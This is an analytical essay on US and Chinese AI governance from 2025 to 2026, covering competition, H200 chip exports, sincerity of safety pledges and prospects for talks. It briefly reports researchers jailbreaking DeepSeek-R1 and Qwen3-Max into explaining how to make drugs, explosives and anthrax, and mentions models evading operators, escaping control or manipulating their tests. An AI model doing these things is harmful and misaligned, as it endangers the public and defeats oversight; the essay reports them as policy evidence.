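Suppose a government thinks a measure would prevent harm worth *B*. The measure would have a cost at home, *C*, such as delayed products and angry companies, and would also lose the government ground worth *R* to its rival. The government adopts the measure if *B* is greater than *C* + *R*. Competition explains a rejection only when

$$C < B < C + R$$

because only then would the government have adopted the measure if it had no rival. If *B* is smaller than *C*, it would have said no anyway, whatever it says about the rival.

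Nobody can put reliable numbers on these quantities, but the inequality still implies some predictions. If competition explains the gaps, we would expect governments to drop measures that delay their best models and keep those that don't make them lose ground. We would expect them not to sell the rival anything that helps it catch up. We would also expect them to be interested in limits that bind both countries, since a country loses much less ground by following a rule if its rival has to follow it too. A government that neglects measures that would lose it little ground, supplies its rival or turns down mutual limits probably has some other reason for what it does.

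### Trump and the American lead

Trump pulled his AI security order on 21 May 2026, saying he wanted to protect the American lead over China. *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I really thought that could have been a blocker."

The draft would probably have blocked little, if anything. *AI Governance by Phone Call*, by the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), describes the voluntary scheme as about as modest as a federal measure on frontier AI could be. The fear that reached Trump was mostly about what the scheme might become. His former AI adviser, David Sacks, called him that morning, reportedly to warn that voluntary review could turn into licensing and give China the lead. The expectation of losing ground can therefore stop a measure that imposes very little burden now. This makes the competition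 explanation harder to test, because almost any rule could later become stricter.

In September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed with a call for slower AI development from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) also counts Google's leadership among the supporters. Trump rejected the idea the next day, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". In May, his argument about China had matched what some powerful technology executives wanted. He made the same argument in September even though several of the leading companies wanted the opposite, so it can't be only a cover for the industry's wishes.

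Trump also said that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen". If he believes that, *B* is close to zero for him and he would reject a slowdown even without a rival. A verified slowdown in both countries would preserve the American lead he wants, yet he showed no interest in one, perhaps because he doubts that anyone could verify it.

Ordinary neglect explains the lack of visible progress on screening DNA orders better than competition with China does. Enforcing the screening, as Trump's own plan recommended, would hardly slow any AI company.

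### China's swings between control and growth

Chinese leaders rarely explain a particular decision as openly as Trump does, so the evidence has to come from patterns over time. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan argue that Beijing loosens its control over technology companies when it feels technologically behind and tightens it when it feels strong. They divide the years since 2017 into four phases.

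| Phase | Confidence and economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go Era", 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up, with growth of about 6.5% a year | National AI plan, heavy investment, few rules |
| "Crackdown Era", 2020 to late 2022 | Many in the Party thought China had largely caught up; growth rebounded to 8.4% in 2021 | A $2.8 billion fine for Alibaba, rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes |
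| "Catch-Up Era", late 2022 to early 2025 | ChatGPT showed that China was behind; growth fell to 3.1% in 2022 | Softer rules on generative AI, plans for a national AI law delayed |
| "Crossroads Era", from early 2025 | DeepSeek's R1 model restored confidence, but the economy stayed weak | Labelling rules, faster adoption of AI, more attention to frontier risk |

China's 2023 rules on generative AI are the clearest case of dilution. The internet regulator's April draft would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data and output, which no developer could do. Scholars published objections, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the July version was milder. Zhang Linghan, a leading scholar, titled an analysis "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

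Fear of falling behind American companies was part of this, but youth unemployment had also reached 21.3% that June. Singer and Sheehan point out that technological confidence and economic growth moved together until 2025, so the first three phases can't show which mattered more. The two have moved apart since DeepSeek's success. Beijing would be expected to tighten its rules if confidence matters more, and to leave companies alone if growth does. It has added rules on labels, ethics reviews and companion chatbots, which partly supports the first view. But it has tightened least where rules would delay the best models, and has not made frontier testing compulsory.

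AI Plus, China's programme for bringing AI into traditional industries and infrastructure, is mainly a growth policy. Party leaders announced it at their annual economic conference in 2024. In mid-2025 Singer and Sheehan still considered it more of a rallying cry than a detailed policy, but local governments were already responding. Liaoning province, for example, aimed for an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) by 2027. According to the Jamestown Foundation, China's most enthusiastic advisers see AI as a new source of growth, and one economist expects it to partly offset the effects of an ageing population. China would need growth and have an ageing population even without an American rival, so AI Plus is weaker evidence of competition than it first appears.

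The Chinese pattern is also a problem for the general claim. China loosened its rules when it was behind, while Trump rejected rules because the United States was ahead. Euronews (2026) adds that a country that has nearly closed the gap is unlikely to agree to slow down, which is roughly the opposite of what Singer and Sheehan's cycle suggests. If being behind, level or ahead can each explain a lack of rules, competition alone doesn't predict whether a country will have them, so the claim has to specify what each government fears losing.

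### The two action plans of July 2025

The US government's AI plan of July 2025 is about dominance, while the Chinese government's plan of the same month is about global cooperation. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* argues that they nevertheless converge.

| | American plan | Chinese plan |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption at home | Places to try AI tools under relaxed rules, programmes for particular industries | AI Plus in manufacturing, health care and farming |
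| Exports | Packages of American technology with government support, mainly for friendly countries | Sharing AI through international bodies, especially with developing countries |
| Open models | Government support, with release left to the developer | A stronger open-source ecosystem |
| Safety | Named risks and responsible agencies | General calls for risk assessment and tiered rules |

Both plans also call for more data centres and more electricity to run them. Just Security comes close to making the competition claim when it concludes that both governments seem to think they can manage the risks after gaining an advantage, and that neither wants strong safety measures that competitors might ignore.

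The plans don't prove that competition explains both gaps, though. Two governments that want productivity and exports would write similar plans even if they weren't rivals. Their policies had also been moving in opposite directions, with safety becoming less important in Washington after Biden and more prominent in Chinese policy documents. If rivalry were the main cause in both countries, we would expect safety to have become less important in both. The change of president explains the American shift more directly.

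### Selling H200 chips to China

The sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China is the hardest case to explain by competition. Companies use the H200 to train and run advanced AI models, and Singer and Sheehan thought a shortage of such chips might be holding DeepSeek back. The US had restricted exports of such chips to China since 2022. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers.

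The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse such exports, and now they would judge each application separately if it met these conditions:

- The chip is no more powerful than set limits on processing and memory speed, and is already on sale in the US.
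- The exports delay no American orders and take no factory capacity away from American customers.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau are at most half of its shipments to US customers.
- The buyer screens its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely, and the sale breaks no rule on military use.
- An independent American laboratory tests samples from every shipment in the US.

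Under the third condition, China could get up to a third of the two countries' combined supply. The new policy covered only exports from the US, so chips made in Taiwan had to pass through the US first. Covington (2026), a law firm, notes that Trump imposed a 25% import duty on chips of this kind the day before the rule took effect. The US government therefore earned money from the trade.

The administration required an independent laboratory to confirm a chip's technical specifications before the chip could be sold to China, while its tests of dangerous AI models remained voluntary.

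AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the US government approved chip sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, and that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, pressed his staff to speed up approvals. He had publicly defended the policy, saying it would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

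Competition is an empty explanation if it covers both withholding chips and selling them so that Chinese companies have less reason to build up Chinese suppliers. A simpler explanation for this decision is that Nvidia's sales, months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and better relations with Xi outweighed the lead over China. Four months later, Trump cited that lead as his reason for pulling a voluntary testing order.

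Beijing's response fits the competition claim better. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that China was letting in only a limited number of the chips. By November about 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne. Chinese companies wanted more computing power, but the government put independence from American technology first, accepting slower progress on today's models for a stronger position later.

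The United States then tightened its controls again. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule in force from 19 November requires licences for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese-owned companies, and for exports to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. Nvidia said the same week that it was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, but gave no reason. Huang had just resigned amid a personal scandal, and the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), saw the rule as a sign of the scandal's influence on policy. If that is right, American controls on a rival depended partly on one executive's standing.

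### Measures that survived the race

Some binding measures have lasted in both countries despite burdening companies. China has required safety assessments for public chatbots since 2023, when it was most worried about being behind, and its companies still caught up considerably. In March 2026, Chinese developers had built seven of the 28 most capable language models on one index, according to Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026). Euronews reported that Stanford's AI Index put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one that month.

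China has stayed competitive through three years of required checks before release, though its companies might have moved faster without the rules. That gives officials little reason to expect that a few more tests, of whether models help with pathogens, would make China uncompetitive. Competition is therefore a poor explanation for leaving those tests out.

The cyber scare of 2026 produced something similar in Washington. Anthropic's Mythos Preview worried banks and other institutions, according to Fortune (2026), and the White House moved towards testing. It also reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to the model (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). OpenAI faced less scrutiny for a model that was almost as capable, but officials did restrict one of America's best models in the middle of a race.

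This episode suggests a change to the claim. Rivalry makes safety measures more burdensome, but it can also make a danger look worse, because a hostile state could exploit it. In the inequality, rivalry can raise *B* as well as *R*. Governments would then pay most attention to dangers that involve a foreign enemy, such as hacking and model theft, and less to a model that escapes control by itself. Trump's June order, with its focus on cyber skills, fits this version of the claim quite well.

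### Lobbying by companies

Sacks lobbied against the May order, and Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also called Trump to oppose it, according to Kahn. But Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported the voluntary system, so the order was defeated by a few people with direct access to the president, not by the industry as a whole.

Lobbying and competition are hard to separate as explanations because lobbyists cite competition with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when Beijing published its national AI plan, and argues that technology companies helped spread those fears. An executive with a commercial motive for avoiding a delay will often make a strategic argument, and the official who hears it may believe it.

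Rivalry and lobbying favored opposite policies in a couple of cases. Lobbying prevailed on the H200 for most of a year, but on the slowdown, Trump's wish to stay ahead prevailed over the wishes of several leading companies. Lobbying also works in China, where companies helped soften the 2023 rules, although it is much harder for outsiders to observe.

### Agencies with expertise but no authority

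Another possibility is that the people who understand frontier risk can't act on it. Kahn reports that the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies fought over who should test models, and that CAISI's experts don't necessarily have access to the classified information they need. The Bureau of Industry and Security's official notice of November's chip rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, even though export controls are the bureau's speciality.

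The weakness of American agencies explains why American policy is erratic better than it explains the direction policy has taken. Officials had spent weeks agreeing on the May order before Trump cancelled the ceremony. The agencies were too weak to defend the text, but that doesn't explain why anyone wanted to stop it.

The explanation fits China better, because the Chinese bodies that study frontier risk can't refuse to register a model. No public evidence shows that anyone has blocked a frontier-risk test for fear of the United States. It seems more likely that no one with the power to require such a test has made it a priority.

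### Political control in China

Beijing has kept its burdensome political tests for chatbots because the Party considers political content a serious danger. That concern explains the contents of China's binding rules better than competition does.

Some of the loosening that looks like a concession to competition may instead reflect a new estimate of the risk. Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials came to see chatbots as less threatening than social media, because a chatbot gives a forbidden answer to one person, while a post can reach millions.

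The Party's interest in stability also reaches beyond censorship. Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, describes growing official concern that AI will put people out of work, as well as public anxiety about it. That could lead Beijing to restrict some uses of AI for reasons that have little to do with the United States or frontier risk.

### Disagreement about the risks

Some officials and experts may simply think the dangers are small. Garekar writes that Trump and his allies dismiss safety concerns as overblown or self-serving. Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee in China, said at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount" and that China shouldn't hold AI back over "one concern or another" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

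*What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found that much of China's technology and policy community was sceptical of a slowdown but had not rejected it. Many sceptics questioned Amodei's motives, and others doubted that his plan was feasible. In conversations, some influential policy experts said they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in slowing development as one response.

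In June and July 2026, Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies said that safety might require slowing down. Chinese media covered this, but the Chinese government made no official statement until September, after Amodei's essay combined a slowdown with tighter chip controls on China and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the output of a stronger one). Sheehan and Zhuang conclude that the official criticism was overwhelmingly about how Amodei and others talk about China, and only lightly about slowing down.

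Chinese state media took the suspicion further. The Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes experts who thought that Americans on both sides of the debate wanted to contain China.

Amodei's plan would have limited China's access to chips and protected the American lead, so China could expect to fall further behind under it. Beijing's refusal is therefore weak evidence about whether it would accept mutual limits. Its response to a proposal that treated both countries equally would show much more about what it thinks of the risks.

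### How much competition explains

Competition probably explains the US federal government's refusal to delay frontier models better than any other single factor. Trump cited China both when powerful executives opposed a measure and when leading companies asked for one. His doubts about the risks made the decision easier, and the H200 sales show that he would give up some of the US lead for other benefits. Competition explains much less about measures that wouldn't slow the industry, such as DNA screening.

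In China, competition, along with the weak economy, helps explain the softening of 2023. Competition may also explain some of the government's attachment to open models. It is a weaker explanation for the lack of compulsory frontier tests, which seems to have more to do with priorities and who holds authority.

The two governments also seem to fear different things. American officials worry about losing first place. Chinese policymakers, as Asterisk recounts, grew up with the lesson that "those who fall behind get beaten", a line Mao adapted from Stalin. For them, it concerns the country's development as a whole. The Wire China argues that China doesn't appear to be racing towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers are competing in other ways, partly because of limits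 on their industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities.

As a result, the same event could push the two governments in opposite directions. If a Chinese company released the world's best model, Washington would probably become even less willing to slow its own companies down. If Beijing followed its pattern since 2017, it might feel secure enough to regulate more strictly, unless China's economy was still too weak.

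## Whether China is uniquely insincere

Many Americans who want AI development to slow down think the United States can't slow down because they assume China won't. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) writes that he often hears this reasoning, and that people in the industry who defend American strategy on such grounds often admit they aren't China experts. If Beijing's safety statements are unusually insincere, the assumption becomes more plausible and Chinese promises are worth less in negotiations.

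The argument against singling China out has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The United States has a gap between its safety statements and its practice.
2. China has one too.
3. The two gaps are alike in kind and size.
4. The same cause, competition, explains both.
5. So China's gap is no special evidence that its government is insincere.

### Objections to the premises

Washington still has a gap between what it says about AI safety and what it does, even though Trump's posts promise little. Ten days before he received Xi in September 2026, Trump wrote that the only guardrail America needs is a strong and smart president, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). But his administration has promised a fair amount elsewhere. Its action plan called for enforced screening of DNA orders, and in November Bessent spoke of keeping "human judgment firmly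 in command" of AI, as quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

A defender of Beijing could say that its statements are mostly wishes for the world and that its rules are still being written. One promise is harder to explain that way because the Communist Party addressed it to its own officials, so it is hard to dismiss as diplomacy. In 2024 the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets policy for years ahead, called for an "AI safety supervision system". Many observers expected a Chinese safety institute that would test frontier models, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. CnAISDA appeared instead, and in late 2025 it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. Officials could still reply that *anquan*, the word translated as "safety", is broad and that the existing registration system is the supervision they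 meant.

The gaps between what the United States and China say about AI safety and what they do at home differ in kind. Washington replaced a reporting requirement with voluntary arrangements, while Beijing wrote binding rules about other harms and left frontier risk to guidance. There is also no common unit for comparing the size of the gaps. But both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, and neither requires developers to test for the dangers it describes. That similarity is enough to support the argument that China is not uniquely insincere.

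The premise about a common cause is also doubtful, since competition explains the American refusal to delay models better than it explains China's missing tests. In *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (December 2025), Kulacki reports a Chinese expert's view that the prospect of human-level AI drives neither Party policy nor most private investment in China, which goes to robots and other products with immediate uses. By September 2026, however, Chinese laboratories were as focused as American ones on building superintelligence, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026).

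The argument holds if each gap between statements and practice has an ordinary explanation that involves no deceit, even if the gaps have different causes. Low priority is such an explanation, but it is awkward for Beijing, because a government that keeps calling a danger grave while giving it low priority starts to look insincere.

Even if all the premises were true, the argument would show at most that China is not unusually insincere. The American statements may be insincere as well, so China's resemblance to the United States would not show that China is sincere.

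Some evidence about China's motives also doesn't depend on the gap between its statements and its practice. China Media Project found that an expert commentary published with version 2.0 of the safety framework said the framework was meant partly to "gain international trust in safety and compliance" so that Chinese AI could expand abroad. This commercial motive doesn't make the safety motive false, since a company that tests its products to win customers has still tested them. It does suggest that Beijing will put more effort into whatever foreign customers can see.

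### How much a gap tells us

Bayes' rule shows how far an observation should change someone's mind. Let *I* mean that a government is insincere about AI safety, *S* that it is sincere, and *G* that it has a gap. Then

$$\frac{P(I\mid G)}{P(S\mid G)} = \frac{P(I)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(G\mid I)}{P(G\mid S)}$$

If sincere and insincere governments are almost equally likely to have a gap between their statements and their practice, the last fraction is close to 1, and a gap is very weak evidence that a government is insincere.

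Suppose an observer starts undecided, at 50%, and thinks that 95% of insincere governments would have a gap. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| Share of sincere governments that have a gap | Probability of insincerity after seeing a gap |
|---|---|
| 85% | 53% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 20% | 83% |

The accusation that China is insincere depends heavily on how often sincere governments fall short of their own statements. The Biden administration probably provides the best American evidence on this, because it named specific dangers and gave officials deadlines, but still left companies free to release a model after an alarming test. If it was sincere, at least one sincere government had a large gap between its statements and its practice, which makes the top row of the table more believable.

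This inference is limited because it uses Washington as the baseline and so assumes some sincerity there. An insincere American government's record would not show how often sincere governments fail to act on their statements. One or two administrations are also a very small sample.

Evidence that more sharply distinguishes sincere from insincere governments would be more useful. China's regulator could fairly easily add a test of whether models help with pathogens to its existing registration system, but China hasn't had it do so. Suppose 60% of insincere governments would leave out such a test, but only 20% of sincere ones would. The omission would then triple the odds of insincerity, raising the observer's estimate from 53% to 77%, assuming it provides evidence beyond the general gap.

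Other evidence suggests sincerity. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The Carnegie scholar Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The article didn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion, but its main readers are Party officials. If a sincere government were three times as likely as an insincere one to let such a warning appear, the observer's estimate of the probability that China is sincere would rise back to 53%.

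The same method applies to the US. Enforcing DNA screening would also require little sacrifice from the US, and its failure to enforce it should count against it in much the same way.

None of this excuses any government. If most great powers neglect frontier testing, a Chinese failure to test is weaker evidence about Chinese intentions, but a dangerous model is just as dangerous. American failings mainly affect what can be inferred from China's conduct, rather than how much blame China deserves.

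### The case that China is worse

China now promises more on AI safety than the United States does, can bind its companies more easily, and is harder to check. Each of these makes the gap between its statements and its practice look worse, and together they make a serious case that China is uniquely insincere.

In late 2025, Alex Colville, a researcher at China Media Project, and his colleagues easily got DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to explain how to make drugs, explosives and anthrax. The trick they used on Alibaba's model had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier, but OpenAI had long since blocked it. Colville asks why a country so fixated on regulating AI trails one with hardly any AI regulation on such a basic matter. He thinks Beijing puts national strategy first. It has built its policy around open models, and a real fix would probably make them less accessible. He argues that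 Trump's retreat, though it may dismay scientists, doesn't make Beijing's rhetoric any more sincere.

In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, Yaqiu Wang (2026) attributes the quietness of that debate to "control, not consent", so the silence of Chinese engineers is poor evidence that nothing is wrong. Thorbecke notes that in the US, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have pressured their own companies over unreleased models they reportedly consider too powerful to launch safely.

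The power to bind is the strongest part of this case. Colville's experiment is weaker evidence about sincerity because it tested two companies' products. It shows what Chinese regulation had neglected, whether from indifference or inattention. The experiment is also becoming outdated. In autumn 2026, according to Thorbecke, Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek hired a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control, and Alibaba kept its most powerful model closed.

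Chinese secrecy can also hide good conduct. Lee writes that DeepSeek reportedly ran frontier evaluations for some time without publishing them. The US government has become more secretive too.

### The case that the two are alike

On 14 September 2026, Trump and China's foreign ministry both dismissed calls for a slowdown. Sheehan and Zhuang found that scepticism in China's technology and policy circles mirrored American reactions. Each government also describes the other as the danger. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyber attacks. Two months earlier, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had warned that "certain countries" could use American models to mass-produce cyber weapons.

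In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) explains why two different governments might behave alike. If American companies slow down and China doesn't, Washington may lose an important advantage. If Beijing holds its companies back but suspects that American laboratories are secretly continuing, it has a strong reason to stop holding them back. Both countries face the same problem, so much the same behaviour could be predicted from each without knowing anything about its government's character.

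Chinese companies are also not alone in falling short of their safety promises. None of those that signed the commitments made at a 2024 summit in Seoul had fulfilled them by late 2025, according to AI Frontiers. However, compliance was patchy worldwide, and Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories.

However, similar incentives don't prove similar intentions, and none of these writers set out to measure sincerity. The argument also leaves out Beijing's greater power to act.

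### The case that the United States is worse

China has binding national rules specific to AI, while the United States has only restrictions on foreign access. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls the Chinese regulations the world's "most extensive and detailed" and says they didn't dramatically slow innovation. If he is right, Trump's main reason for refusing to regulate is a poor one, because China, his chief rival, has regulated AI and kept up.

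Sheehan doesn't conclude that America is worse, but Kulacki comes close. He writes that China's leaders appear more concerned about governing AI than American politicians are. In his account, Trump won the money and support of technology magnates by promising them free rein, then moved against state regulation and pressed allies to weaken their own. An opinion article in *Nature*, which Colville was answering, argued that China leads the world in AI governance and that other countries should join the organisation China proposed.

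This case is fairly strong on deepfakes, companion chatbots and other everyday harms. It is much weaker on frontier risk, because China's binding rules don't include tests for dangerous capabilities. Kulacki also wrote before the US measures of 2026, including a pre-release review that the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* describes as "strident, if nominally" voluntary. Technical safety research is also more mature in the US, as Sheehan says, so American models could be safer in some respects despite the lack of rules.

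Most of this is evidence about how well each government protects people, which is a different question from whether it is sincere.

### The case against comparing them

The United States has openly dropped the aim that China still professes. A government can't be insincere about an aim it has dropped, and its conduct doesn't show how a government that held the aim would behave. On this view, the American record since 2025 is useless as a baseline for judging China's sincerity.

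Lee gives a different reason for caution. She thinks the American debate is between safety and speed, while the main Chinese debate is between control and speed. Chen's September 2026 essay listed six categories of AI risk, starting with political security, which included the danger that a convincing fake of a senior leader could cause unrest. Lee asks whose control Xi means when he calls for human control of AI.

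The objection holds for comparisons of general promises, but Washington has not disowned every safety concern. The Trump administration still professes concern about cyber attacks and biological weapons. China's framework names both dangers, so the two governments can be compared on them. On loss of control, China is better compared with the Biden administration, which professed the aim of preventing it.

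### The four tests side by side

The table applies the four tests only to frontier risk, as of early December 2026. "Certainty" means how well public evidence supports the answer.

| Test | US federal government | China |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a binding rule? | **No.** The June order and the September accord are voluntary, and the binding state laws are not federal. Certainty: high. | **No.** Frontier risks appear in guidance, while the binding rules mostly cover content, labels and chatbots. The new ethics reviews might reach some frontier projects. Certainty: fairly high. |
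| Are there staff and money? | **Partly.** CAISI has expertise but only $10 million, and the National Security Agency's share of the work is secret. Certainty: medium. | **Partly.** State-backed laboratories can test models, but none has the job of testing all of them, and budgets are unpublished. Certainty: low. |
| Is the rule enforced? | **No.** There is no federal rule to enforce. Certainty: high. | **No.** The regulator enforces its content rules and has no frontier rule to enforce, though it may press companies privately. Certainty: medium. |
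| Is the aim kept when it costs something? | **Rarely.** Trump shortened the review period and rejected a slowdown. The reported limits on Mythos Preview and Fable 5 are exceptions. Certainty: medium. | **Not so far.** Beijing accepts delays for political control but has not required them for frontier safety. Certainty: low. |

Neither government clearly passes a test that the other fails. But in a table about political content or labelling, China would pass on rules and enforcement, and most of the support for the case that America is worse comes from those areas.

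The cost test says the most about sincerity, and it is also where outsiders know least about China.

### Whether sincerity matters for negotiation

Sheehan thinks the two countries can make progress without settling whether either is sincere. Under his proposal, "AI safety in parallel", each government would reduce the risks from its own models, whatever the other does, because it considers that essential to its own security. Binding agreements would be welcome but not necessary. Talks would let the two sides share warnings about new threats and ways to test for them, such as checking whether a model can find new pathogens or evade its operators.

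Sharing test methods carries some danger, because working out how to test for a capability can come close to working out how to build it. Sheehan suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, Americans should probably want even an adversary to adopt it.

He replaces trust with what he calls confidence. Americans shouldn't simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk very seriously, but a long conversation tends to reveal whether the other side has thought hard about the risk and worked on safeguards, which helps predict what it will do. Former American officials quoted by Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, make a more pragmatic argument. Talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, which would be valuable even if every Chinese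 promise were empty.

McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) from before the May 2026 summit, expects much less from talks. McGuire led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden. He argues that China won't accept effective limits while it believes it can catch up with the United States and doesn't fear reprisal for cheating. He gives several reasons:

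- At the 2024 talks in Geneva, Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls.
- China has long refused substantive arms control, and its military strategists describe it as a way for great powers to protect their advantages.
- China never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis. Washington and Moscow had agreed on nothing substantive about nuclear weapons before it, then signed a hotline agreement and a partial test ban within nine months.

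The 2024 promise about nuclear weapons doesn't change his mind, because it didn't constrain China's AI development. He proposes "maximum pressure" through tighter chip controls, which he expects would stretch the American lead from eight months to perhaps eighteen or twenty-four. He thinks Beijing would then want limits on American models badly enough to accept limits on its own, and would fear that superior American models could catch it cheating.

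Neither McGuire nor Sheehan relies on trust, and both would refuse to trade chips for safety promises. They disagree about whether talks can achieve much before the balance of power changes.

The evidence from Geneva is less clear than McGuire suggests, since China's delegation included people who were not diplomats. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* describes a milder disagreement, in which the Americans wanted to discuss technical matters and the Chinese wanted a broader conversation. It confirms that Beijing has often asked for looser chip controls as a condition of talking. But it quotes an adviser to the Chinese government who thinks this condition may no longer be necessary, now that Chinese laboratories have released a run of impressive models. In November, Washington tightened its chip rules three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the meeting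 still went ahead.

Maximum pressure has two further problems. *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) found that Beijing loosens its domestic rules when it feels behind. If that pattern holds, a longer American lead could strengthen Washington's negotiating position but also make Chinese laboratories less careful. The plan also assumes that the United States would agree to restrain itself once it was two years ahead. Trump has refused to slow down precisely because America is leading, so Chinese officials would have good reason to doubt that assumption.

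Sheehan's proposal also has a weakness. China's safety framework already shows that some Chinese experts understand frontier risk well, but three editions have not produced a compulsory test. More evidence of understanding may not help much if China still lacks a decision to require testing. The talks may also reveal little understanding. Seth Center, who led the American team in the earlier dialogue, complains that China's "scripted" diplomacy doesn't suit a subject as fluid as AI.

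Events since both men wrote partly support each of them. The incident channel agreed in September and the exchange of testing methods that Bessent announced in November are both close to what Sheehan had in mind, though there is no public sign that the exchange has happened. Neither measure restricts what China can build, so McGuire's prediction hasn't failed. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, shares some of McGuire's pessimism and thinks that firmer joint steps might need "some accident or crisis".

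Wagman, who once chaired a risk group at the international body that fights money laundering, wants binding limits that don't depend on trust. The two governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a sharp rise in the share of AI research done by AI alone, or models that get better at manipulating their tests. When the signs appeared, specified kinds of development would slow or stop. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying makes sense. McGuire thinks nobody could verify such an agreement. Some of Wagman's signs, like a jump in computing power, might be visible from outside a country, but only people with access to the laboratory can see how a model behaves in testing.

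How much sincerity matters depends on what the two sides are negotiating. It matters a great deal for a limit on development that outsiders can't check, but little for a warning channel or an exchange of test methods, where each side gains from taking part and loses little if the other is bluffing. In cases between these, a government's interests may be a better guide to what it will do than its honesty. Thorbecke points out that a party as preoccupied with control as China's has little reason to let autonomous machines act unchecked, whatever it says to foreigners.
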